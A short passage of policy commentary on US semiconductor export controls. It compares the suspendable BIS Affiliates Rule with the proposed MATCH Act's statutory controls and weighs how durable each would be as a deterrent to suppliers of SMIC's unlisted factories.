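BIS could not suspend a law with a notice, as it could the Affiliates Rule. ChinaTalk notes that no future administration could undo the MATCH Act's core controls on its own. Amuse on X objects to the bill for this reason, and cites the Affiliates Rule as a control that was useful because Trump could trade it away. A rule that might disappear in the next round of talks does much less to deter suppliers from building up business with SMIC's unlisted factories.
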